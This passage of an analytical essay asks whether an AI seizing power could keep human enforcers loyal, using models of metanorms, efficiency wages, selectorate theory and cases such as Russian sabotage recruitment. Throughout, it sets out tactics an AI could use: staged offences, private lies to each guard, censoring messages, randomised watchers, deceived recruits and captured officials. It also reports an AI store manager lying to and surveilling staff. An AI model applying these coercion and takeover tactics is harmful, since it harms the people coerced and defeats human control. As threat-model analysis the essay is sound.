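The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied metanorms, meaning the willingness to punish people who fail to enforce a norm. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), he simulated 20 simple agents. Each repeatedly got a chance to cheat, which gained the cheat 3 points and took 1 point from every other agent. Any agent who saw the cheating could give up 2 points to make the cheat lose 9. The agents with the highest scores left the most copies of themselves in the next generation, with occasional random mutations.

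Punishers took a loss and got no direct return, so the willingness to punish died out and cheating took over. Axelrod then let agents punish anyone who had seen cheating and let it pass. The punisher again lost 2 and the punished agent lost 9, almost the same losses as in the ring of three guards. Axelrod concluded that these metanorms let the population prevent cheating if it started from favourable enough conditions.

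Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reran the simulation with computing power that Axelrod did not have. Over long runs, the norm had collapsed most of the time, whatever the starting conditions. One cause was that when nobody cheats, agents who would forgive a cheat do just as well as agents who would punish one, so the willingness to punish can drift downwards without any visible effect. Then, when somebody does cheat, too few agents respond. In a ring of guards, the willingness to punish could decline in the same way over a few quiet years, and the AI might not find out until a guard first refused.

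Axelrod's result also depended on extreme penalties. In one round, an agent could gain at most 3 by cheating, but could lose up to 171 as punishment for it and up to 3,078 for not punishing other cheats. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for leniency, and the cost of imposing it, to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. They thought the lower figures more realistic. People may complain to someone who arrives late to a meeting, but they seldom criticize colleagues who don't complain.

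Raising the gain from cheating from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, a stranger result but a more encouraging one for a coercer. The greater temptation led to more cheating, so agents who let cheating go unpunished had more chances to get caught, and the willingness to punish stayed high. An AI could get this effect by staging offences, much as Rahman's restaurant owner secretly takes money from the till. For example, it could tell guard 1 to pretend to sleep on duty and see what guard 2 does. If guards can't tell which offences are staged, it isn't safe for them to ignore any.

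Somebody still has to punish guard 2 for failing the test. Axelrod's simulation assumes that someone will, because a single trait governs an agent's willingness to punish both cheats and lenient agents. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without that link. Real guards could easily be willing to do one but not the other. For example, a guard may be happy to stop thieves but refuse to inform on a friend.

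The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson proposed a more ambitious version in 1992. Their punishers punish offenders, people who fail to punish offenders, people who fail to punish *those* people, and so on without end. In the words of their paper's title, punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or Anything Else)". If being punished is worse than going along, a group can get stuck with almost any behaviour, however harmful, and that could include working for an AI that everybody hates.

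Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, accepted the logic of the endless version but said it "seems like a mathematical trick", since it is hard to believe that people punish in this way at the fifth or sixth remove. They instead assumed a finite number of layers and a slight tendency to copy the majority. Punishment is needed less often at each higher layer. If people fail by mistake 1% of the time, roughly one case in 100 calls for punishing an offender, one in 10,000 for punishing somebody who let an offender off, and one in a million for the next layer. Shirking such a rare duty saves almost nothing, so at some layer even a weak urge to conform outweighs the saving. Once that layer is stable, it stabilises the one below, and so on down to the original behaviour.

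The urge to conform can be very weak. Henrich and Boyd measure it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means people copy only the majority and 0 means they copy only whoever does best. Without punishment, conformity would need a weight above 0.5 to sustain cooperation. To sustain a single layer of punishment, it needs a weight of roughly the error rate times the punisher's loss, divided by the punished person's loss. With 1% errors and losses of 2 and 10, that is 0.002.

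This suits an AI that does all the watching itself, since its guards would bear a burden only when there was somebody to punish. An AI could also influence what each guard believes the majority is doing. But the calculation starts with a group in which almost everyone already obeys and punishes, and people offend only by mistake. It shows how such a group could stay that way. People who want the AI gone will refuse on purpose, and probably much more often than 1% of the time.

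Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, describe how mutual policing could start. A lone punisher suffers heavy losses and soon gives up, but people often punish offenders as a group when it is worth the trouble. In their model, willing punishers signal to one another and act only if there are enough of them. Such punishment can spread even when few people are willing at first. An AI would be an excellent organiser, since it could ask every guard in private, "Would you act if nine others did?", and give the order only after ten had said yes.

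The punishers in the model have a reason to say yes, because they belong to a group that benefits from the cooperation they protect. A guard who hates the AI gets no such benefit and would do better to say no, or to say yes and then stay at home. A guard who says yes gladly is a willing supporter, and rule by fear was supposed to work without willing supporters.

### What people do in experiments

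Experimental evidence supports the "anything else" claim. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game in which each contribution to a common pot made both the contributor and the group poorer. People still contributed more when they could punish one another. But most people thought it was socially inappropriate not to contribute, probably because they had carried over a rule from ordinary life, where chipping in usually helps. An AI might exploit a rule like that, perhaps that you don't leave colleagues to cover your shift. It would be harder to establish a rule that its guards had no sympathy with to begin with.

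*What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) compares two theories of why people punish. One holds that they do it to uphold their group's norms, and the other that they do it to get better treatment for themselves. Wherever the theories made different predictions, people behaved as the second predicted. They avoided spending money to reform cheats who were a danger only to others.

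That is a problem for the ring, because a guard who sleeps on duty harms the AI but not the guard at the next post. *The Evolution of Norms* considers why A should punish B for what B did to C, and gives a formal argument that such punishment can be rational and that groups need it to keep behaviour stable. The two findings are compatible. A guard has little inclination to start punishing on the AI's behalf, but once the ring is working, fear of the next guard is a good reason to do it.

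### Enforcement as a shared expectation

The economist Roger Myerson examined Hurwicz's circle of guards in *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009), a lecture in Hurwicz's honour. Hurwicz's strictest test of enforcement requires every illegal move to be worse than some legal one, whatever anyone else does. The circle fails this test because a guard surrounded by shirkers does best by shirking. It passes a weaker test that Myerson proposed, under which rules are enforceable if each person's best move is a legal one when they expect everyone else to follow the rules.

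Officials who police one another could sustain any of many rival sets of rules, a result Myerson intended. The US constitution is only a document, and anybody could write a different one and start acting on it. Officials would punish this as treason, but what counts as treason depends on whose constitution people accept. Myerson concluded that culture and tradition determine which one people accept by making one set of rules a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

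An AI could therefore take power without any force of its own if it could change what people expect of one another. But it would start at a disadvantage, because its guards already share a focal point in the existing law, which treats the AI's orders as crimes. A guard deciding whether the others will obey the AI or the local police has good reason to expect them to obey the police, unless the AI already controls the police.

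Myerson also found that each watcher in a ring must know about more than the guard being watched. To judge whether guard 2 has been doing the job, guard 3 has to know what guard 1 did and how guard 2 responded. In a longer ring, each person soon has to know what most of the group has done. Rulers have dealt with this by keeping courts and councils, where high officials can all see how the ruler treats each of them. If the ruler punishes one of them unfairly, the rest lose trust, everyone begins to abuse their own power, and the regime becomes vulnerable to its rivals. The officials hold the ruler to fair treatment because they would lose their privileges if the regime collapsed.

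An AI could supply the knowledge without a court, since it can watch the whole ring at once. It would have more trouble supplying the motive, because coerced guards would celebrate the collapse of the regime that courtiers dread. The AI could give them something to lose. In a 1974 model by Gary Becker and George Stigler that Myerson builds on, an official's future rewards must be worth at least the gain from abusing the office divided by the chance of detection. If a guard can make 10 from a bribe and has a one in five chance of being caught, the rewards at stake must be worth at least 50. With near-perfect surveillance, little more than 10 would be enough. The AI could therefore pay guards much less than a human king would have to, but it would be relying on pay for much of the obedience that Kavka's tyrant gets through fear.

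Promises of pay raise a further problem, which Myerson had already studied in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008). A leader who has won power is tempted not to pay the people who helped. Would-be supporters foresee this, so the leader can credibly recruit only a few of them unless a third party can judge the leader. Leaders do better if they organise their supporters into a court that could bring the leader down.

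If an AI speaks to each guard separately and cheats one, the others never hear of it, so no guard can count on the rest to make the AI keep its word. Telling the guards how it treats each of them would make the AI's promises more believable, but would also give them a common grievance when it broke a promise.

### What an AI could do with private messages

Threats may work better than promises when they are made in secret. Suppose an AI messages three guards at the same time. It tells guard 1 that guard 2 will punish any neglect, guard 2 that guard 3 will, and guard 3 that guard 1 will. None of this is true yet, but if all three guards believe it, they all have a reason to start enforcing, which makes the messages true.

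The guards don't have to believe the threat firmly. A guard who thinks the AI is probably bluffing, and puts the chance of punishment at 25%, will still do the rounds if the burden of doing them is 2 and the penalty for skipping them is 10. Each guard then sees the other two doing their rounds and becomes more confident that the threat is real. The AI can block any message in which a guard admits to hating the work, so everyone in the building could want to quit while believing the others are loyal.

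The AI can also make plotting difficult. In a fixed ring of 1,000 guards, six neighbours could stop work together. Five of them would be watched by fellow plotters, so only one would face a penalty. The six would save 12 a day between them and lose 10. If the AI instead picked each guard's watcher at random every day and told only the watcher, six plotters would hardly ever be watching one another. The chance of punishment would be close to the share of guards who still enforce, so guards would gain by refusing only after more than 80% had joined, and organising 800 people is hard on a network that the AI controls.

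This serious argument shows that "every enforcer needs a further enforcer" does not by itself lead to an endless chain. An AI could send a thousand different lies every morning and remember them all, which a human tyrant could not do.

### What the guards could do about it

Guards must be physically near the people they punish, though, so the AI has to draw its watchers from the people on the site. With 12 guards at a data centre, ten have to refuse before refusing is worthwhile. Only two of a refuser's 11 colleagues then still enforce, so there is an 18% chance that the colleague watching him is one of them. Ten people can meet in a car park and leave their phones and earpieces inside to avoid being overheard. They may fear an informer, with good reason, but a guard would have to expect the AI to win before informing on the others.

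A single guard can also skip a shift to find out whether neglect is punished. Suppose the guard has the same watcher every day, who either always punishes neglect, with probability *q*, or never does. A guard who obeys for 100 days loses 200. A guard who skips the first day and is punished loses 10, then loses another 198 by obeying for the other 99 days, for a total of 208. A guard who skips the first day and isn't punished can stop working for good and loses nothing. The average loss from skipping the first day is therefore 208*q*, which is less than 200 unless *q* is above 96%. So the AI has to make the guard almost certain of punishment over 100 days, whereas for a single day it only had to persuade the guard that the chance was above 20%.

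Changing the watchers every day would help the AI, because one quiet day would reveal less about the next. A penalty that people don't recover from would also help. If the penalty were 1,000 instead of 10, the experiment would be worth trying only if *q* were below about 17%. But then a guard would have to be willing to cripple or kill a colleague for missing a shift, on the orders of a machine they both want to be rid of.

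The AI is weakest when the first guard refuses openly. A tyrant in the same room could shoot that guard, but the AI can only order another guard to act, and everyone present may know this. If the second guard hesitates, the rest see it. Until then, the AI could tell each guard in private that the others were loyal. Afterward, each guard knows that the others also watched somebody refuse and go unpunished, and no message from the AI can make them forget it.

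## Can hired or deceived enforcers end the chain?

Coerced guards all hope that the AI fails, but a guard who wants the wages, or who thinks the orders come from a lawful employer, does not. If such guards stay at their posts with no enforcer above them, premise 4 of the regress is false for them, and the chain can stop at the first enforcer.

### What keeps a paid guard loyal?

An enforcer who works for money needs no overseer as long as the job is worth more to them than betrayal. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how much a job must be worth before people will do it properly. They assumed that an employer cannot watch everyone all the time and can punish idling with nothing worse than dismissal. If an idler can immediately get an identical job, dismissal is no punishment and everybody idles. So the employer has to pay an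 efficiency wage, which is more than people could expect to get after losing the job.

Let *J* be how much better off a person is with the job than without it, counting the future as well as the present. Let *e* be the burden of a month's work and *q* the monthly rate at which the employer catches idlers. As in Becker and Stigler's model of officials, people work when

*qJ* ≥ *e*.

Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture slides, gives the value of the job as

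*J* = (*w* − *e* − *z*)/(*r* + *b* + *a*),

where *w* is the wage and *z* is a person's income when out of work. The rate *r* measures how much people discount the future, *b* is the rate at which jobs end for reasons other than idling, and *a* is the rate at which people without jobs find new ones.

Suppose a guard needs $1,000 a month to make up for the burden of the work, and lives on $1,000 a month without a job. The AI takes two months on average to catch an idle guard (*q* = 0.5), and a dismissed guard takes four months on average to find other work (*a* = 0.25). Let *b* be 0.02 and *r* 0.01. The job must then be worth at least $2,000 more than unemployment, which requires a wage of $2,560 a month. A wage of $2,000 would make the job just worth taking, and the extra $560 keeps the guard from risking dismissal by idling.

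An AI that watched every camera might catch an idle guard in about six days, which would raise *q* to 5. The job would then have to be worth only $200 more than unemployment, and the wage could fall to $2,056.

But these figures are about idling, which a guard hopes to hide. A guard who takes the technician's money and opens the gate, or goes to the police for a reward, expects to lose the job anyway. Catching the guard sooner makes no difference, so loyalty depends only on whether *J* is higher than the bribe or reward. Better surveillance lets the AI pay its guards less, but this also makes them cheaper to bribe. Any offer above $2,000 is enough to turn a guard paid $2,560 a month, while $200 is enough for one paid $2,056.

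To outbid an offer of $50,000, the AI would have to pay each enforcer $16,000 a month, or about $21 billion a year for the 111,111 enforcers in the pyramid over a million workers. A rich enough AI could pay that. But the same money would give each worker a raise of almost $1,800 a month, and many of those who had refused to work might accept that. Paying enforcers this much makes more sense when there are few of them, or when the people they guard would refuse to work at any wage.

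How much the AI must pay its guards to stay loyal also depends on how long they expect the job to last. Shapiro and Stiglitz observe that people who will have to leave a firm anyway might as well cheat it. If the guards think the police will shut the AI down in about two months, it has to pay $40,000 a month to outbid the same $50,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that a deal between people and a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI was capable of taking over. A guard who believes this expects to lose the job once robots can do it, and so has less to lose by betraying the AI now.

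Scarce jobs have the opposite effect. If a dismissed guard could never find other work, $3,500 a month would outbid $50,000. But an AI would have to control nearly every employer to close off other work, and an AI with that much control would be unlikely to still need its first guards.

### Who stands behind the wages?

A guard could hand over a bond of, say, $50,000 at the start and lose it by betraying the AI. This may be a cheaper way to secure loyalty, but Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that the employer could invent an offence and keep the money. A large bonus after years of service has the same flaw, because the employer gains by dismissing the guard just before the bonus is due. A reputation for honesty helps only partly, since recruits often don't know how the employer treated others.

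Weekly wages require much less trust than the grand promises that Myerson's autocrats make to their supporters. If the AI stops paying, the guard loses a week's money and can leave. This makes ordinary wages the more promising option for an AI.

But a guard's wages are only worth having if a bank releases the money, shops accept it, and the police stop other people from taking what he buys with it. Deceiving a guard depends on the same institutions. A guard who thinks that a bank owns the servers obeys because banks really do employ guards, and because the law would side with the bank if it dismissed him. In both cases, the AI's control over the guard depends on enforcement by people who don't know they are helping it.

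Borrowed enforcement also covers only what the law allows. If the technician refuses to replace the cooling pump, a guard can lawfully escort him out of the building, but cannot break his arm or lock him in until he does. A guard ordered to do either has good reason to ask who is giving the order. The AI can therefore use the law to remove a technician who won't work, and then hire another. This doesn't force anyone to work, so it is enough only as long as somebody will take the job.

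### An AI that hired and dismissed people

In 2026 an AI tried to manage people while relying on others for enforcement. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Tom Ryan reported in the trade publication RetailWire that Luna had no body but had a company card, a phone number and an email address, and monitored employees through the shop's security cameras.

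Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). At a café run in the same way, an AI agent advertised for a barista, read applications, interviewed people by phone and offered someone the job. Finding people and persuading them to work for an AI manager was evidently not difficult. But Andon Labs was the shop workers' legal employer and guaranteed their pay, so they did not have to rely on Luna to pay them.

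OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classes Luna's conduct as an AI incident because its lies and its surveillance of staff directly harmed them. Luna also had trouble with discipline. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that Luna had written the attendance policy but forgot about it and had to be told to look it up.

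MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Luna first suggested a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after further guidance from the company. Human staff considered the legal and ethical implications before dismissing the worker. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger model would probably remember its own rules. But it would still need a legally recognised company to end someone's employment, and people to change the locks if the dismissed worker kept coming in.

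### Strangers who commit sabotage for pay

Luna's staff sold candles and books, but handlers in Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe have recruited strangers online and paid them to start fires, plant explosives and vandalise buildings.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has been collecting cases with the think tank GLOBSEC. Its *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95% of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive, and almost all the Kremlin sympathisers wanted payment too. About 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person.

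The recruits were paid little. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, reports offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for serious offences such as murder. A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI that money was the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland. Many recruits never received what they had been promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Lithuania got a used car instead of the promised €10,000.

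So a distant employer can get strangers to commit serious crimes, sometimes for less than a guard would earn in a month. Amodei's point that people already act for others they have never met holds even for arson. Cheating the recruits did not end the campaign, because the handlers could find new ones who had not heard about the cheating. Shapiro and Stiglitz's doubts about reputation favour the employer here.

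The failure rate is harder to establish. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) describes an earlier version of the ICCT and GLOBSEC data, covering 110 incidents up to July 2025. Saboteurs carried out 89, and authorities foiled the other 21, or 19%. The researchers thought the true number of foiled plots was much higher, because intelligence services do not always disclose them. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, which would put the failure rate above half. The services have an interest in publicizing their successes, but they also know about plots that researchers cannot count.

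An enforcer would have to get through many more jobs than a typical saboteur. If 19% of jobs fail and each failure removes the recruit, only 12% of recruits get through ten jobs. If half fail, about one in a thousand does. Standing guard attracts less attention than burning down a warehouse, so the daily failure rate should be far lower, but a guard has to come back every day. Failure also matters more in enforcement, because a guard who fails to stop the technician achieves nothing for the AI, while RUSI notes that even a failed attack can serve a saboteur's purpose by spreading fear and using up police time.

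Russia's handlers themselves seem to have found that casual recruits have limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026) reports findings by the ABW, Poland's internal security service, that in 2024 and 2025 Russia put more emphasis on cells drawn from organised crime and preferred people with experience as soldiers, police officers or mercenaries. Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in those two years, as many as between 1991 and 2023, and the ABW reported 62 arrests.

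*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) studied 145 low-level agents and found that the word "disposable" doesn't fit many of them. More than a third took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in more than one country. Their networks were strongly hierarchical, with intelligence officers working through handlers and intermediaries. The officers' inconsistent security sometimes exposed direct links to the Russian state. An AI would probably be more careful, and it could do a handler's job itself. But Russia has also relied on the intermediaries' personal contacts. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) reports that former recruiters for the Wagner mercenary group now look for Europeans in financial trouble.

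### When pay turns into fear

Criminal networks in northern Europe also hire strangers for violence, many of them children. OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025) reports that gangs have offered recruits as young as 13 up to €20,000 for shootings, bombings and arson. Sweden's national police chief, Petra Lundh (2026), told a security conference that 127 children under 15 were suspects in murders or murder plans by November 2025.

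Lundh said that the gangs practically never pay what they promise. Children who change their minds find it hard to refuse because of threats, pressure and debt. These recruits come for the money and stay out of fear, so hiring them doesn't end the chain, because someone has to make the threats believable. Some pressure, such as blackmail, works from a distance, but a threat to hurt a child needs someone who can reach the child. Sweden's gangs have plenty of such people. Lundh put the number active in or linked to criminal networks at nearly 70,000. An AI that hired its first enforcers online and then cheated them would have nobody to carry out such a threat.

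An AI could simply pay its enforcers. The gangs may cheat because their recruits are young, easily replaced and unable to complain to the police, but an AI with enough money would not need to do the same. The Swedish evidence is therefore more useful for judging what happens when pay stops than whether an employer that paid as promised could keep its enforcers.

Arrests mostly reach the people below the one who gives the orders. Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a task force against hired violence in April 2025. It made 193 arrests in its first six months, according to Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM*. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* lists those arrested as 63 perpetrators, 84 recruiters, 40 people who helped in other ways, and six instigators. The total reached 280 by the end of the first year, according to Associated Press' *Europol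 task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles 'violence-as-a-service'* (2026) reports that investigators had linked 1,417 people and more than 14,000 online accounts to the trade.

Instigators made up 3% of the early arrests, partly because there are fewer of them. An AI would be even harder to arrest. But a coercer needs its enforcers in place, and the police can remove them without finding out who hired them.

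### What happens when the guard finds out?

Some of Russia's recruits did not know whom they were working for. ICCT often found this among the youngest, the 25 people aged 21 or under. RUSI describes Ukrainians who did not understand the true nature of their tasks. ICCT also identified 26 perpetrators with clear pro-Kremlin views, all but one of whom knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Deception can thus supply people for a task, but it is hard to tell how many of them would have refused if they had known, since someone who will burn down a shop for €10,000 may not care who is paying.

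An AI might try to persuade those who do care. Bengio and colleagues count persuasion among the skills that would make a rogue AI dangerous. But winning an argument with a guard would not be enough, because guarding people for an AI that has seized power means facing their anger every day, and perhaps prison later.

The AI could start persuading the guards before they find out, by working arguments into ordinary conversations about shifts and repairs. But it could hardly ask a guard to approve of an AI seizing power without arousing suspicion, so it would have to avoid the subject on which it needed the guard's agreement.

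Once a guard learns that the AI is giving the orders, the AI can argue its case openly. It might offer more money, say that the technician is lying about the AI's plans, or argue that the guard is already guilty and has nothing to gain by confessing. Some guards would probably stay. But the technician can argue back, the police can offer leniency, and both can use AI to help make their case. The AI would also have to persuade every guard who found out, because any one of them could reveal the secret.

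### Does this end the regress or postpone it?

Suppose a paid guard makes the data centre's technicians obey for three years and never thinks of leaving. The AI has then needed only one enforcer, with no one to control the guard. If the regress is a claim about how many people an AI must recruit, this case is a counterexample.

But the guard's loyalty still depends on other human enforcers. Police and courts protect the guard's wages and make the supposed employer's authority believable. In Myerson's account, these officials do their jobs because each expects the others to uphold the law. The AI has nobody left to hire, but its short chain depends on the state's much longer one. The guard therefore does not end the chain, because the last link must hold without another human enforcer.

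Once the AI is discovered, those institutions turn against it. A bank can freeze its accounts, which cuts off the guards' wages. Guards start to expect a raid, so the job looks less likely to last. The police can offer rewards or immunity to guards who betray the AI. Each of these changes gives guards less reason to stay, and they would probably happen together. Poland has already made it easier to betray a foreign employer. Polskie Radio reports that in 2025 the country's internal security agency, the ABW, launched a chatbot in four languages through which people can report offers to carry out sabotage.

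The AI could lessen the effect of a bank freeze by compensating guards with services. It might do a guard's other paid work or give medical advice that the guard can't get elsewhere. Those services would keep their value for as long as the guard could reach the AI, but they would not directly provide food or protect the guard from arrest.

The more people the AI employs, the sooner it is likely to be discovered. Suppose each enforcer has a 0.1% chance every month of finding out the truth and convincing the police. With ten enforcers, the AI has an 89% chance of keeping its secret for a year and a 30% chance of keeping it for ten years. With 100 enforcers, the chance of keeping it for a year is 30%, and with 1,000 it is about six in a million. Keeping the enforcers apart would help, since fewer of them could share what they know, but the AI could not plausibly recruit the 111,111 enforcers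 of the large pyramid by deception.

The AI might need only a delay. If it could become self-sufficient within ten years, as Cotra thinks more likely than not, ten enforcers would give it a fair chance of never facing the regress. If self-sufficiency took fifty years, which is Lee's median, the chance of keeping the secret that long would be about one in 400. The AI could improve those odds by meanwhile winning over the few officials who decide whether the police investigate and whether the bank freezes the account.

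## Can a small loyal core be the last link?

An AI that relies on deceived guards is at risk if any of them learns the truth. It could instead rely on a loyal core, a small group of people who know whom they serve, want it to succeed, and control everyone else. The technician could tell them nothing new about the AI. If they need no enforcer above them, they are the last link in the chain.

The oldest answer to the regress is that a small loyal core can be the last link. Its proponents disagreed about which motives keep the people closest to a ruler loyal, and an AI could offer some of these motives much more easily than others.

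### Opinion, profit and conviction

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, wondered why a few people can so easily govern many. The governed always have more force than their rulers, so he concluded that rulers depend on opinion. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his Praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

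Hume had two main kinds of opinion in mind. Guards may believe that the government does people good and that no other would easily do better. They may also believe that the ruler has a right to power, usually because the government is old. Pay, fear and affection can strengthen a ruler's authority, but Hume denied that they could create it. A tyrant whose only authority came from fear would frighten nobody, because one man's bodily force "can reach but a small way". The rest of his power depends on what people think and on what they believe others think.

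An AI without a body starts with less than Hume's tyrant because it has no physical strength and no ancient claim to rule. But it can earn money without governing anyone, an advantage Hume did not consider. He argued that people look to a ruler for rewards only if they already expect him to have authority, but an AI could pay ten people before it had power over anyone else.

About two centuries before Hume, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie gave profit a much larger role in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*. He pointed out that palace archers turn away poorly dressed people with no weapons, but not well-armed men with a plan. He argued that a tyrant stays in power because of five or six people who advise him and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more under the six hundred, who give them provinces to govern and money to manage. The six thousand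 do so much harm that only their patrons' influence protects them from the law. Each layer gains from the tyranny and has reason to fear its end, so nobody has to force the six to serve.

La Boétie nevertheless thought the six had made a terrible bargain. A tyrant's favourites own nothing securely, because he can take back whatever he gave them. La Boétie compared them to the animals in a fable who visit a sick lion's den, where the fox sees many tracks going in and none coming out. He claimed most tyrants of the past were killed by their own favourites, who could not trust them. His account therefore explains how a small core can end a tyrant's chain of enforcers, and also why that core so often turns on him.

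To end the regress, Hurwicz relied on guardians who sympathise with the rules they enforce, such as honest judges, and so need no guard of their own. He called them "intervenors" and thought they might be rare but did exist. An intervenor needs both the wish to make others behave and the means, which could be power, money, charisma or people's respect. Some people might serve an AI out of similar conviction, because they admire it or believe it would govern better than humans do. But one sympathetic colonel would be more useful to it than ten admirers with no weapons, office or keys, because the colonel could make others obey.

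The colonel would also bring soldiers who already obey him. If the AI allied with a faction inside a government or an army, as Carl Shulman discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast, it wouldn't have to recruit La Boétie's six hundred, or the six thousand under them, itself. But these subordinates might stop obeying if they learned what their superiors had agreed to.

### Why ten insiders cost less than a hundred

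A small core is cheap to satisfy. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) explain why in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, using selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders can spend money on public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everybody, or on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to the people they choose.

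Suppose a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. A leader who needs ten supporters can instead give each one $100, which they would prefer. A leader who needs 100 supporters can give them only $10 each, so they would rather have the public good. Supporters would value the two policies equally if there were 50 of them. An AI with a core of ten could therefore make everybody else poorer and still keep those ten satisfied.

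The leader can pay the ten even less if many other people could take their places. A challenger might offer them more than $100 to switch sides, but could drop them after winning. In the model, nobody knows whom the challenger will favour until then, so a defector's chance of a lasting place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. A defector can expect an average of $50 in each later round if 20 people are eligible for the ten places, but only $1 if 1,000 are eligible. With 1,000 eligible, the current leader can pay each of the ten less than $100 without losing anyone.

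Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claimed in a 2003 book that the size of the winning coalition accounts for most of the effects of democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found the argument appealing but objected that the statistical method omitted relevant variables, which biased the results. That dispute does not affect the arithmetic of dividing $1,000 among ten people.

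The argument about defectors applies less well to an AI's core. A general who abandons one dictator for another may end up with nothing, but a core member who goes to the police does not need a place in anybody's coalition. The law protects everyone, and a prosecutor can offer immunity in writing. Fear of exclusion would keep the core loyal only after the AI had destroyed or taken over the state that could make such an offer.

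### Who would believe the AI's promises?

An insider who is easy to replace has good reason to doubt a ruler's promises. This is why Myerson finds that a ruler gains from having a court of insiders who could bring him down.

In Myerson's numerical example, a ruler collects 90 a year and has to fight a challenger about once every five years, with the help of captains who bring troops. Each battle costs every captain 5, and the side with more captains is more likely to win. When each leader can negotiate the force that suits him best, he has 30 captains and promises each 2.5 a year, or 75 in total. But he can govern without them between battles, so he is tempted to keep all 90.

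How many captains he can recruit depends on what they could do to him. If he deals with each one separately, so that a captain he cheats can leave but nobody else finds out, he cannot credibly recruit anyone against a rival with more than 12 captains. If the captains meet and can all refuse to fight the next battle, he can compete with rivals who have up to 16. If they can depose him immediately, he can compete with rivals who have up to 38.

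Captains also have to believe that enough others will join. A leader with five captains, facing a rival with 30, could not attract a sixth who expected no one else to follow, even by sharing all his revenue. Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions in dictatorships restrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite real access to the state, access that also strengthens his potential challengers.

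An AI that has to work in secret would rather keep its helpers apart, but then each helper has only the AI's word for how it treats the others. Myerson suggests that a clandestine organisation such as al-Qaeda may need a secure base where its activists can gather with their leaders. An AI could bring its core together in a video call, but it could also fake the other nine people on the screen. The members would have to meet in person to be sure their colleagues existed, and they could then make plans without the AI hearing them.

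Stalin terrorised his own supporters and still kept power until he died. Myerson accepts that an established tyrant can make people too suspicious of one another to act together. But a leader whom everyone expected to terrorise his supporters could not have recruited the ones he needed to win power, so Myerson concludes that the early supporters of such tyrants must have misjudged them. An AI's supporters could make the same mistake. A core has to believe that the AI will look after it, and that belief can hold the chain together for years even if it is false.

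### What happens to the core once the robots work?

Myerson's captains have some protection because the ruler expects to need them again, but it weakens as battles become rarer. Suppose the captains can only refuse to fight next time, and the ruler has an even chance of winning each battle. Under Myerson's formula, he can credibly promise them at most 40% of his revenue if a challenger comes every five years, but only about 8% if one comes every century. An AI with working robots might never need its human captains again.

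Mohseni (2026) gives a precise version of this worry in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI reaches full output per unit of resources only if humans get at least a share *m*, which sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, its output per unit falls to a fraction θ of the full amount. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it does not need them. The share *h* would leave humans exactly as well off as they were before AI.

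Mohseni proves that if the AI does not care about people at all, some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other if and only if

θ < 1 − max(*m*, *h*).

Such an AI gives people resources only to keep up its own production, and their cooperation is worth at most 1 − θ of its output. In one of Mohseni's illustrations, *m* is 5% and *h* is one third, so a deal can benefit both sides only while the AI is less than two-thirds independent. At 80% independence, it would give up at most 20% of the resources, but people would need more than 33%.

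People may also be able to threaten the AI. Let γ be the fraction of its full output that they could destroy if bargaining failed, where γ is no larger than θ. Whenever max(*m*, *h*) is below 1 − θ + γ, some division leaves people better off than before and is still better for the AI than a breakdown. An AI that is 80% independent would give up as much as 40% of its full output if people could destroy 20% of it. Once the AI is fully independent, such a division exists only if γ is larger than *h*.

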